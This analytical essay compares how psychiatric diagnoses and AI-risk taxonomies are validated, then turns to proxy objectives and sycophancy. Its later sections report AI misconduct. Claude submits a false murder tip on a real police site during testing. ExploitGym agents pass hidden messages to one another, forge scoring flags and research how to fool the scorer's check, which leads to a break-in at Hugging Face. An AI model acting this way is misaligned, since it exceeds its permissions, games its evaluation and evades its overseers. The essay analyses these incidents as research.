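Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, argue that psychiatrists had been confusing the validity of a category with its utility. A category has *utility* if a clinician can learn something worthwhile from it, such as the likely course of an illness or which treatments may help. It has *validity* only if it marks a real division.

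Kendell and Jablensky accept two kinds of evidence that a disorder is a valid category. One is a known underlying abnormality that clearly differs from those behind similar conditions, such as the extra chromosome in Down's syndrome. Where doctors know only the symptoms, Kendell and Jablensky look for a *zone of rarity* between the disorder and similar conditions, where few people have a mixture of symptoms. If we plotted how many people had each combination of symptoms, two valid disorders would appear as two peaks with a dip between them. Some people may fall in the dip, just as a few people have chromosomes between the typical male and female patterns, as long as they are much rarer than the people at the peaks.

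Most attempts to find such valleys had failed, although Kendell and Jablensky stressed that researchers had made few attempts of the right kind. Fried's later review of the evidence on depression found no valley between depressed and healthy people in the general population. Kendell and Jablensky also pointed out that a disorder can run in families without being a distinct entity, contrary to what Robins and Guze thought. Tall parents tend to have tall children, for example, yet no natural boundary separates the tall from the short.

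Requiring a valley in the distribution seems too strict, though. Blood pressure varies smoothly across the population, yet high blood pressure damages arteries and causes strokes, and lowering it with drugs prevents some strokes. Without a valley, somebody has to choose where to draw the line, but the people on either side can still differ. Doctors can also choose the line well. Aftab contrasts the thresholds for high blood pressure, which doctors set to manage the risk of heart disease, with psychiatric thresholds that don't clearly optimise anything.

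Kendell and Jablensky warn that once a term such as "schizophrenia" comes into general use, people start to treat it as a thing that explains the symptoms, when it may only summarize them.

### Clusters of mechanisms

*What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* compares four answers to its title. Kendler, Zachar and Craver reject the essentialist answer, which suits diseases caused by a single faulty gene but not disorders with many causes and unclear boundaries. They also reject the view that disorders are social constructions, because it leaves out the shared physiology by which doctors could recognise the same disorder in different cultures. They think the DSM implicitly treats its diagnoses as practical kinds, which need no common cause. Their own answer is the *mechanistic property cluster*, a version of Boyd's theory in which mechanisms at several levels reinforce one another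 and produce the typical features of a disorder. This allows for many causes and atypical patients, while still giving researchers mechanisms to look for.

Tsou, in *Natural kinds, psychiatric classification, and the history of the DSM*, offers schizophrenia as an example. Drugs that reduce the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, relieve delusions and hallucinations. Large doses of stimulants, which increase dopamine activity, can cause the same symptoms in people without schizophrenia. Both findings point to a mechanism, but it may not be specific to schizophrenia. Phillips, Frances and colleagues (2012), in *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis*, quote DSM-5's planners, who noted that newer antipsychotic drugs had also gained approval for bipolar disorder and hard-to-treat depression. Dopamine may explain psychosis wherever it occurs, in which case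 the mechanism does not match the diagnosis that Tsou wanted it to support.

In *Mental Disorders as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, Fried (2026) accepts that mental disorders form clusters but denies that the clusters settle how many disorders there are. Even if researchers could measure everything relevant about everyone's mental health and plot each person as a dot, the dots would form overlapping clouds, and researchers would still have to decide where to draw the lines. As a caution, Fried points out that people grouped fish by appearance, but a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to many other fish. Fried concludes that clinicians, researchers and policymakers need different classifications. Kendler and colleagues could accept most of this, so the disagreement matters mainly to people who hope for a single correct list.

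The philosopher de Canson has extended the theory from psychiatry to disease in general. On this account, two patients have the same disease if the same mechanism underlies their symptoms, test results, response to treatment and likely course of illness. The mechanism must be at work throughout the illness, so a shared initial cause is not enough. Smoking may give one person lung cancer and another heart disease, but these are different diseases because the first involves uncontrolled cell division and the second involves blocked arteries.

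De Canson allows that depression and anxiety may not be separate kinds, but says that the real psychiatric diseases would then be whatever research eventually finds in their place. "Fever of unknown origin" is similarly not counted as a disease, because it is a label for patients who share a symptom and perhaps nothing else. This may well be correct, but it shows a weakness in the extension. If every category that lacks a mechanism is judged not to have been a disease, no such category can count against the theory.

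### Do different disorders share causes?

Robins and Guze expected further research to separate disorders more clearly, but it largely showed how much they overlap. Many patients met the criteria for several disorders at once, and the planners quoted by Phillips and colleagues conceded that one class of antidepressants worked for a wide range of anxiety, mood and eating disorders. Psychologists began to look for what explained the overlap. Internalizing disorders, such as depression, panic and social phobia, tend to occur together, as do externalizing disorders, such as drug abuse and antisocial behaviour, according to *Multidimensional transdiagnostic inventory of psychopathology*.

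In *The p Factor* (2014), Caspi and colleagues used repeated mental health assessments of about a thousand people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973, covering ages 18 to 38. They found that a single *latent factor*, an unobserved variable inferred from how measured scores rise and fall together, accounted for much of the overlap among disorders. They named it *p*, after the *g* of intelligence research. People who scored high on *p* had more difficulty in daily life, more mental illness in their families, harder childhoods and more signs of impaired brain function early in life.

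In its simplest form, such a model treats a person's score on disorder $i$ as

$$x_i = \lambda_i \, p + e_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the disorder depends on p, and $e_i$ is everything else that affects it. If the scores are standardised and the $e_i$ are unrelated to one another, the correlation between disorders $i$ and $j$ is $\lambda_i \lambda_j$. Two disorders that each depend on p with a strength of 0.7 should therefore correlate at 0.49.

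But the same correlations can arise without p. Fried contrasts symptoms with readings from ten different scales, which agree because each person has one weight. Insomnia causes fatigue, and fatigue makes it hard to concentrate, so these symptoms would occur together even without a common source. Suppose several symptoms all aggravate one another equally, until each pair correlates at 0.49. The equation above would fit perfectly, with every $\lambda$ equal to 0.7, but p would correspond to nothing in the patient. Better statistics on the same correlations can't separate the two explanations. Treating one symptom might, because curing the insomnia should relieve the fatigue if one causes the other, but not if both merely reflect p.

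*Beyond DSM Categories* makes the related complaint that psychiatrists have too often treated a factor as a disease because it recurred in new data. It proposes that they should first require evidence about the factor's mechanism, development, specificity and clinical use. By this standard, p remains a description, and Caspi's findings about families and childhoods are a reason to keep investigating it.

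Genes offer another kind of evidence, because insomnia can't change a person's inherited DNA. Grotzinger and colleagues, in *Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders* (2025), analysed data that included more than a million people with a diagnosis. Five genetic factors explained, on average, about two-thirds of the genetic variation in each disorder. One factor linked schizophrenia with bipolar disorder, and another linked depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. The other three covered compulsive disorders, neurodevelopmental conditions such as autism, and substance use. Within the schizophrenia–bipolar group and the depression–anxiety group, the researchers found very few stretches of DNA that affected only one disorder.

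To a geneticist, the right number of divisions therefore seems to lie somewhere between one and fourteen. But two disorders can be genetically similar without sharing a mechanism. For example, a gene that disturbs sleep could raise the risk of depression only by causing insomnia. People with different disorders also have children together more often than chance would predict, and Border and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can inflate genetic correlations.

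### The next DSM

In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association published its plans for the manual's next edition. The committee in charge doesn't claim to be listing natural kinds, Aftab reports, and thinks that clinicians can't wait for perfect knowledge of the boundaries. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) sets out four domains for each assessment:

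- contextual factors, such as income, upbringing, quality of life and how well the person copes from day to day
- biomarkers and other biological factors
- diagnoses, at different levels of specificity and severity
- transdiagnostic features, meaning symptoms such as anxiety that occur in many conditions

Under the plan, a clinician who knows little about a new patient could record only a broad category, such as psychosis, and replace it with a specific diagnosis later. In an example that Aftab relays, a patient has prolonged grief disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and alcohol use disorder. The clinician would also record the patient's low income, insecure job, childhood abuse, irritable bowel, anxiety, and an overreactive amygdala seen on a brain scan.

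For now, most patients' records would have little listed under biomarkers. The committee acknowledges that, outside Alzheimer's disease, no biomarker is accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis. It mentions some candidates, including a protein that signals inflammation. About 27% of people with depression have raised levels of this protein, and they seem to do better on certain other antidepressants than on the most common type. If this holds up, a blood test could begin to divide depression, as Bright's candle test divided dropsy.

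Critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. In *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Ghaemi, who works for the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, and Ruffalo complain that the committee still ignores validity. They say that psychiatrists had identified 14 valid diagnoses before DSM-III, which listed 292, and they call the other 278 inventions. That doesn't follow, since a diagnosis nobody has validated may still be valid. But one of their remedies, ranking diagnoses by the strength of the evidence, seems sensible. Aftab also wants the manual to indicate how well researchers have validated each diagnosis.

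*The DSM needs more than revision* makes nearly the opposite objection, that finer description will make the manual more complicated without making it more useful. It proposes coarse categories as a starting point for discussing what the patient needs. Veldmeijer and van Os (2026), in *Do we understand the real-world consequences of a future DSM?*, worry that a diagnosis can alter patients' sense of who they are, which is an example of Hacking's looping effect. The association has set no strict timetable, according to WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*, so these arguments could still influence the result.

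### Same mutation, different cancer

Cancer doctors can often classify disease by mechanism, which psychiatrists still only hope to do. They used to choose drugs mainly by the organ in which a tumour began. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration approved pembrolizumab for advanced tumours with a particular fault in DNA repair, wherever in the body they grew. In 2018 it approved larotrectinib for tumours in which one of the NTRK genes has fused with another gene. In the trials behind that decision, the drug shrank tumours in about three-quarters of 55 patients, who between them had 17 types of cancer. For these patients, the fused gene was a much better guide to treatment than the organ.

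This approach can fail, as it did with V600E, a mutation in the gene BRAF that leaves a growth signal permanently switched on. Vemurafenib, a drug that blocks the faulty protein, shrinks tumours in about half of melanoma patients with the mutation. Some colorectal cancers carry the same mutation, but in a trial Kopetz and colleagues published in 2015, only one of 21 patients with such tumours responded to vemurafenib alone.

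Prahallad and colleagues had found the likely reason in 2012. In colon cancer cells, blocking BRAF also releases a brake on EGFR, a receptor on the cell surface, which then restarts the growth signal by another route. Melanoma cells have little EGFR, so the same drug doesn't provoke this response. Blocking both proteins works better. In a later trial, a BRAF inhibitor combined with an EGFR inhibitor shrank tumours in about 20% of colorectal patients, against 2% on standard treatment. When the FDA approved another BRAF treatment in 2022 for solid tumours with the V600E mutation, it excluded colorectal cancer.

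Whether the melanoma and the colorectal tumour have "the same mechanism" depends on how much of the cell we include, which is Craver's point about boundaries. They do if the mechanism is only the mutated protein, but not if it also includes EGFR. An oncologist choosing a drug has to include EGFR, so for that purpose these are two kinds of tumour. Grouping them together was still useful, because researchers discovered the role of EGFR by expecting the drug to work in both cancers and then asking why it hadn't.

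### Five tests

These disputes suggest five tests for any category, whether it contains diseases or AI incidents. A category may pass some and fail others, as high blood pressure does.

1. *Common cause.* The members should share a mechanism that produces the features they have in common. It must operate in the cases themselves, because a shared origin, like smoking, can lead to unrelated results. Whoever applies the test should also say beforehand how finely to describe the mechanism, or they can get any answer they like.

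2. *Projection from member to member.* Researchers should be able to take a finding about some members, predict that it holds for others that nobody has examined, and turn out to be right more often than they would be for cases outside the category. The finding mustn't follow from the definition. This test needs no theory of causes, so it is available early on.

3. *Common response to intervention.* A remedy that works on one member should work on the others. It counts for most if it acts on the suspected cause and does little for cases outside the category. Where a remedy fails on some members, as vemurafenib did, the next step is to look for whatever differs in their surroundings.

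4. *A gap at the boundary.* Intermediate cases should be rare. The sample has to include unclear cases from the start, since someone who collects only textbook examples will find a gap whether or not one exists. Failing this test means that people chose the boundary, and they should then be able to say what they chose it for.

5. *Agreement among classifiers.* People who sort the same cases independently should agree much more often than chance would predict. Two analysts could each sort a hundred incident reports and calculate kappa. A high score is weak evidence that a category is real, but a low one undermines the other four tests, because researchers who can't agree on which cases belong together will struggle to find out what those cases share.

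## How do existing lists divide AI risks?

Researchers, companies and governments have published dozens of lists of AI risks, and few of them divide the subject in the same way. A team led from MIT has gathered as many of these lists as it could find into a database, described in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). The first public version, in August 2024, contained 777 risks from 43 documents. The database now contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

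The team began in April 2024 by searching for papers that mentioned AI, some kind of classification and some kind of risk. Together with citations and experts' suggestions, this search produced 17,288 papers and reports. Two researchers screened them using software that learned from their decisions which ones to show next. They stopped after 7,945, when they were no longer finding relevant papers. The team assessed 91 in full and kept 43. People have since recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified. To qualify, a list had to be in English and cover more than one sector, so a list of risks in medical diagnosis would not qualify.

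The team then recorded each category and subcategory in each document as a separate entry. A document with a category called "Privacy risks" and a subcategory about leaks of sensitive information would contribute two entries. The 1,725 entries are therefore headings, many of which overlap.

### Causes and domains

Some of the lists dealt with how risks arise and others with the harm that results, so the team built one taxonomy for each. In both cases they took an existing scheme, tried to sort the entries with it, changed the categories that didn't work and tried again. The taxonomy of causes began as a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In its final form, a coder answers three questions about each entry:

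- *Entity*: did a human or an AI system cause the risk?
- *Intent*: was the outcome an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- *Timing*: did the risk arise before or after the system's deployment?

The coder can also answer "other" to any of these if the case is mixed or unclear. Of the entries it could sort, the team attributed 42% to an AI system and 38% to humans. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%. Far more risks arose after deployment (62%) than before it (13%).

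The taxonomy of harms began as a list of language-model risks that Laura Weidinger and colleagues published in 2022. It had six areas, and the team added a seventh because many entries about system failures had nowhere to go. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes all seven domains and their 24 subdomains:

1. discrimination and toxicity (3 subdomains)
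2. privacy and security (2)
3. misinformation (2)
4. malicious actors (3), which includes fraud and cyberattacks
5. human–computer interaction (2), which includes relying too heavily on a system
6. socioeconomic and environmental harm (6)
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations (6)

The seventh domain is an odd mixture, including systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, systems that are merely unreliable, and the welfare of AI systems.

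### What a list of lists can show

The repository is good evidence of what the people who write these lists worry about and what they leave out. The average list covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20, so a company that relied on a single list would probably miss something. Only 7% of the lists mention risks from several AI systems interacting. The repository also helps with confusing vocabulary. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" may refer to two very different problems, a model leaking its training data and government surveillance.

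Counts of list entries are much weaker evidence about the risks themselves than about the lists. That 42% of the sorted entries present an AI system as the cause doesn't mean AI systems cause 42% of the harm. If twenty lists mention a risk, it counts at least twenty times, even if most of them copied it from the others. A common harm might hardly appear if it is dull to write about.

The judgments about causes are also second-hand, because the coders recorded what each writer presented as the cause and tried not to add their own interpretation. If writers tend to blame software for decisions that managers made, that mistake carries over into the database. Of the 74 documents, 27 didn't define the type of AI system they covered, and another 23 dealt specifically with language models or generative AI. Patterns in the database may therefore mostly reflect what people have written about chatbots.

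Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record how likely or severe any risk is. They still suggest that regulators could address the risks attributed to humans through training requirements and those attributed to AI systems through technical standards, and they quote the percentages for each. The suggestion may be sensible for particular risks, but the percentages do not show how a regulator should divide its budget.

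Combining lists also can't show that the risks in a category share a cause. Someone who combined all the medical dictionaries of the eighteenth century would have found "dropsy" in most of them and might have concluded that it was one of the best-established diseases, but dropsy is swelling that can result from heart, kidney or liver disease.

### Four other schemes

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort risks by who is accountable. They ask whose actions led to the risk, whether those people were acting together, and whether they meant to cause harm. Their method comes from safety engineering, where an engineer starts with the failure to avoid and works through a tree of questions. If the answers at each branch cover every possibility, every case must end up somewhere. The result is six types of risk:

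1. Nobody in particular is responsible.
2. A system has a bigger effect than its creators expected.
3. A system meant to have a big effect turns out worse than its creators expected.
4. The creators knowingly allow harm as a side effect of something else they want, such as profit.
5. Criminals use AI as a weapon.
6. States use AI as a weapon.

Critch and Russell's example of the first type is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. They criticise Yampolskiy's scheme, the starting point for MIT's taxonomy of causes, because it assumes that a system's creators share one intention, which they didn't in the flash crash. Someone using MIT's taxonomy could classify a case like this as "other", but that wouldn't tell an investigator much.

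Critch and Russell also admit that it is easy to make a taxonomy that covers every case. For example, sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would cover them all but be useless. They think a taxonomy is worth having only if it reveals new risks or suggests what to do about them, so they judge it more by its usefulness than its validity.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, divides risks into three categories. *Misuse* is deliberate harm by people using AI, *malfunctions* are failures and unexpected behaviour by the AI itself, and *systemic risks* come from widespread use, such as lost jobs. The report covers only general-purpose AI, so it excludes systems such as a credit-scoring formula. It says its categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and some of its examples show this. Its discussion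 of manipulation, which it places under misuse, includes people who become dependent on a chatbot without anyone having planned it. Another example is an attacker who hides instructions in a web page to hijack an agent that reads it, which is both misuse by the attacker and a malfunction of the agent. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from general-purpose models, however the harm arises.

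IBM's AI Risk Atlas, an online catalogue for companies, sorts risks mainly by where in a system they arise. A risk may come from the training data, the input people give the finished model, or the model's output. Another group covers non-technical risks, such as legal uncertainty, and IBM has since added a group for AI agents. IBM also labels risks as traditional, amplified by generative AI, or specific to it. The atlas therefore treats some risks as common to old and new systems, though the labels alone don't show that the causes are the same.

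*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers only deliberate attacks and divides them first by whether the target is predictive or generative AI. For example, an attacker might slightly alter an image so that a predictive model misclassifies it, or write a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its restrictions. Attackers may try to disable either kind of system, make it produce wrong outputs or extract private information from it. NIST adds a fourth aim for generative models, which is to make them do something their developers had blocked. Both categories include attacks that corrupt training data, and NIST covers agents under generative AI.

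### One false tip in every scheme

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, as instructed. On PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

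Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts several recent cases into four groups, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. According to Fortune, it describes most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. This description seems to fit another of the four groups, in which Claude got at data behind a fee or an access token, but it fits the false tip poorly, because the published accounts mention no restriction in the model's way.

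The other schemes would place the tip as follows.

| Scheme | Where the tip could go | What an investigator would check first |
|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues, causes | AI, human or other; intentional or unintentional | The model's training, or the design of the test |
| Slattery and colleagues, domains | False information, conflicting goals, or lack of robustness | Who might have believed the tip, whether the model acts similarly elsewhere, or how often it mishandles forms |
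| Critch and Russell | Outside the scheme, or "bigger than expected" | What the staff thought the test could affect |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunction, under reliability | Whether the model believed it was only practising, or couldn't tell that the form was live |
| IBM | Output, or agents | The wording of the tip, or the model's permissions |
| NIST | Nowhere, unless someone had planted instructions on the page | The page's text and code |

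MIT's taxonomy of causes is the hardest to apply. The model chose its own task and sent the form, which suggests "AI" as the entity. But people at Anthropic had given it an open-ended task on live websites, which suggests "human", and "other" covers a combination of the two. Whether the incident was intentional then depends on which entity the coder picks. Sending the form was an expected result of the task the model had set itself, but it presumably surprised the staff, so one coder could reasonably write "AI, intentional" and another "human, unintentional". The timing is also unclear, because the incident happened during testing but months after Anthropic had released the model to the public.

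An investigator who wrote "AI, intentional" would probably look for a fault in the model and might recommend retraining it. One who wrote "human, unintentional" would ask why the test allowed the model to submit forms, and might recommend blocking it from doing so. Blocking seems the quicker fix for this test, while retraining might also help customers who use the model on other sites. The choice of category could lead an investigator to try only one fix, when both seem worth trying.

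It is also debatable whether the tip was a malfunction, since the model was following instructions to invent tasks and perform them. If the instructions were the problem, the case doesn't clearly fit any of the safety report's three categories, because nobody meant any harm and the incident didn't result from widespread use.

Critch and Russell's scheme covers only harm on the scale of a society, so it excludes a single tip in a spam folder. It does cover harm to individuals if that harm is widespread enough, as it might be if agents flooded police tip lines across the country. If one company's test caused the flood by accident, "bigger than expected" would fit best. If the company knew about the danger and carried on, the fourth type would fit, and if the agents came from dozens of companies, the first would. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need internal documents as well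 as the model's logs.

NIST's taxonomy is designed to classify attacks, so it has no place for the tip, which had no known attacker. This isn't a defect, because we can expect schemes with different purposes to classify the same incident differently. It is a more serious problem if two people using the same scheme for the same purpose put the incident in different categories.

### Do classifiers agree?

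La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed recent comparison of lists in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, a study of the risks of using AI agents at work. They had a language model write 8,356 short risk scenarios based on 2,078 real job tasks, and added 233 documented incidents and failures. From these they developed 15 risk categories, then checked whether each had a full, partial or no match in ten earlier classifications, including MIT's repository and *TASRA*.

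Nine of the ten earlier classifications fully covered discriminatory outcomes, seven fully covered physical risks, and six fully covered psychological and social risks. None fully covered operational or strategic failures. Eight omitted operational failures entirely, and seven omitted strategic failures. Only two fully covered "erroneous actions", in which an agent misreads a situation, gives bad advice or carries out a task wrongly, although this was the largest category among the generated scenarios, at 30.6%. A language model wrote those scenarios, so the percentage does not estimate how often agents make such mistakes in real workplaces.

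La Malfa and colleagues also found that only two classifications fully covered manipulative behaviour by agents. They say this is because both were built specifically for agentic systems, but one of them is MIT's repository, which covers all kinds of AI.

These figures show that the lists differ in scope, but not whether two people would sort the same case in the same way, because La Malfa and colleagues compared categories with other categories. They also checked whether the 15 categories are distinct by comparing their descriptions. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.01 for vocabulary and 0.24 for meaning. But distinct descriptions don't guarantee that people will sort cases consistently. The DSM's disorders also have distinct descriptions, and clinicians in its field trials still agreed poorly about who had major depression.

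The same study did have 26 workers each classify five scenarios using three schemes: the new one, an earlier one for generative AI, and MIT's seven domains. For a case in which a patient got the wrong medication, a family doctor thought the new scheme captured the danger to the patient, while the generative AI scheme focused on data and privacy and MIT's domains emphasised the technical failure. Workers seldom chose "no good fit", finding a category that fitted in at least 96% of cases under every scheme, but this does not show that they agreed.

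With MIT's domains, 52% of all choices went to the seventh, "AI system safety, failures and limitations". La Malfa and colleagues concluded that it had become a catch-all. A category chosen this often also inflates raw agreement. Two people who each put 52% of cases there at random would both choose it for about 27% of cases. Kappa would correct for this.

A comparison between two AI models illustrates the same problem. La Malfa and colleagues had one model rate how plausible the scenarios were on a five-point scale, and a second model re-rate 370 of them. The two rarely gave the same score, but when the researchers reduced the five points to three bands, the models agreed on 98.9% of the scenarios. But the first model's average rating was 4.81 out of 5, so much of that agreement could be due to chance.

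The agreement figures MIT's team reports are about which documents to include. Before screening, two researchers independently judged 23 randomly selected papers and agreed on 21 (91%). Much of that agreement was probably due to chance, because so few papers in the search were relevant. The team also checked a tenth of the full-text decisions in duplicate and found no disagreements.

A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues say they haven't formally tested whether independent users can sort new risks reliably, and they call for a study with outside coders. Anyone who runs one will have to be careful with the labels, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website uses subdomain 4.2 for fraud, while the published paper uses it for cyberattacks. Two coders could both write "4.2" and mean different risks.

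People who sort real incidents have had trouble too. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms. Paeth and colleagues, who work on it, describe types of incident that are structurally ambiguous, so editors must decide for themselves how to index them. News reports also often leave out details an investigator would need, such as what the developers expected.

These lists therefore remain largely untested for agreement between coders. The false tip suggests that coders would often disagree about entity and intent, though one awkward case can't show how often. They would probably agree more about an ordinary voice-cloning scam, which has an obvious culprit and motive. Until outside coders independently sort the same cases and somebody publishes the kappa values, any claim that one type of AI risk is more common than another will depend partly on who did the sorting.

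## Do predictive systems, generative models and agents fail for the same reasons?

Three causes of failure could plausibly affect predictive systems, generative models and agents alike. Developers train systems on a measure that differs from what they want, systems learn shortcuts that fail in new conditions, and many companies build on the same few models, so their products may inherit the same faults. Showing that a credit score, a chatbot and an agent fail for related reasons requires evidence about how particular systems failed, which listing them under one heading doesn't provide.

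### Selecting on a proxy

An employer who hires the applicant with the best exam marks will sometimes get the one who guessed well. The marks are a proxy objective, standing in for the ability to do the job. Suppose each applicant has a true value $V$, which nobody can observe, and the proxy $P$ adds an error $E$:

$$P = V + E$$

Suppose also that $V$ and $E$ are independent, and that both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and the same variance. The employer picks someone who scored $P = 4$. Since $V$ and $E$ have the same distribution and contribute to the total in the same way, their expected values are equal once we know the total. They add up to 4, so on average the person's $V$ is 2 and the other 2 points are error.

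*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study of what happens when developers train language models hard against a learned score, gives the general formula (2022). If $V$ averages zero and the error averages $\mu_E$, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid P = p] = (p - \mu_E)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means "expected value". A noisier proxy makes the fraction smaller but never negative. The employer will be disappointed, but an applicant with a higher score is still the better bet.

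That stops being true if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Let $V$ have a standard deviation of 1, and let $E$ also have a standard deviation of 1, except in one case in a thousand, where it is 100. The expected true value is then as follows.

| Score $P$ | Expected $V$, all errors normal | Expected $V$, one wild error in a thousand |
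|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.03 |

Ordinary cases almost never reach 8, so nearly every case that does got there because of a very large error, and its true value is about average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves more generally that if the error's tail is heavy enough and the true value's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected true value of the cases above the selection threshold falls back to the average for all cases as the threshold rises.

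Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that selecting for a high score can give worse results than average. With some heavy-tailed errors, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers, so the highest score suggests a poor result.

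### Cost in place of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the clearest case among predictive systems, a tool that a large American hospital used to choose patients for extra nursing and appointments. The hospital automatically enrolled patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

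The tool predicted the cost of each patient's care for the following year without using race, and it was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The gap arose because the health system spent about $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. In the formula, this means the average error, $\mu_E$, was lower for Black patients. Suppose $\mu_E$ is 0 for one group and −1 for another, with equal variances. Two patients who both score 4 then have expected needs of 2 and 2.5, so at the same score, patients in the group that receives less care are more ill on average. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the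 gap would raise the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new versions of the tool on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. According to NIHCM, a health-care research foundation, adding a prediction of chronic illness to the model cut the racial bias by 84%.

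### Approval in place of good advice

Many chatbots learn partly from human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Approval is a proxy for quality, and training on it can lead to *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

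Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. When given posts from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. Participants who discussed a real quarrel with a sycophantic model came away surer that they were right and less willing to make amends than those who talked to a franker one. They also rated the sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality, so training on user approval would reinforce this kind of error.

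Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes sycophancy worse. Mild training does so if answers that agree with a user's false belief earn a higher average reward than answers that correct it. They tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer, and agreement earned more on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Then they had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the selected ones more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence that the error in the reward drives the change, because the same procedure had opposite effects depending on which answers the reward favoured.

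A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and ChatGPT began to validate users' doubts and encourage their anger. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably amplified the problem.

Approval may not be the main cause of sycophancy, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, using three tests. In all nine comparisons, the models already had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score after the initial training on text and a stage of imitating example answers, before any training on preferences began. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage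 points.

Human approval could still have had an indirect effect, because larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of those example answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also describes conflicting results on whether models are sycophantic after the initial training alone. It seems likely that training on approval can amplify sycophancy but isn't necessary for it. Imitating examples could also be called a proxy for answering well, but counting every training target as a proxy would make "proxy failure" nearly useless as a diagnosis, because it would explain any fault in any trained system.

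### A score in place of skill

The Hugging Face break-in began with a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent is given software with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string, or "flag". The score is a proxy for hacking skill. In its technical report on the incident (2026), OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model and that some of them may be impossible.

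Agents stuck on such tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and METR found that about 1,200 did so. Within hours they had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right one without breaking into anything. They held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the forged flags would have passed. The agents spent days researching how to fool the check they expected, and that research led to the attack on Hugging Face.

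OpenAI says the agents' motive was instead to find solutions online. METR also lists this motive, but says it was less common than wanting to learn how the scorer worked. In both accounts the agents were trying to score well, but METR's seems more convincing because many of them were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to expect to find solutions.

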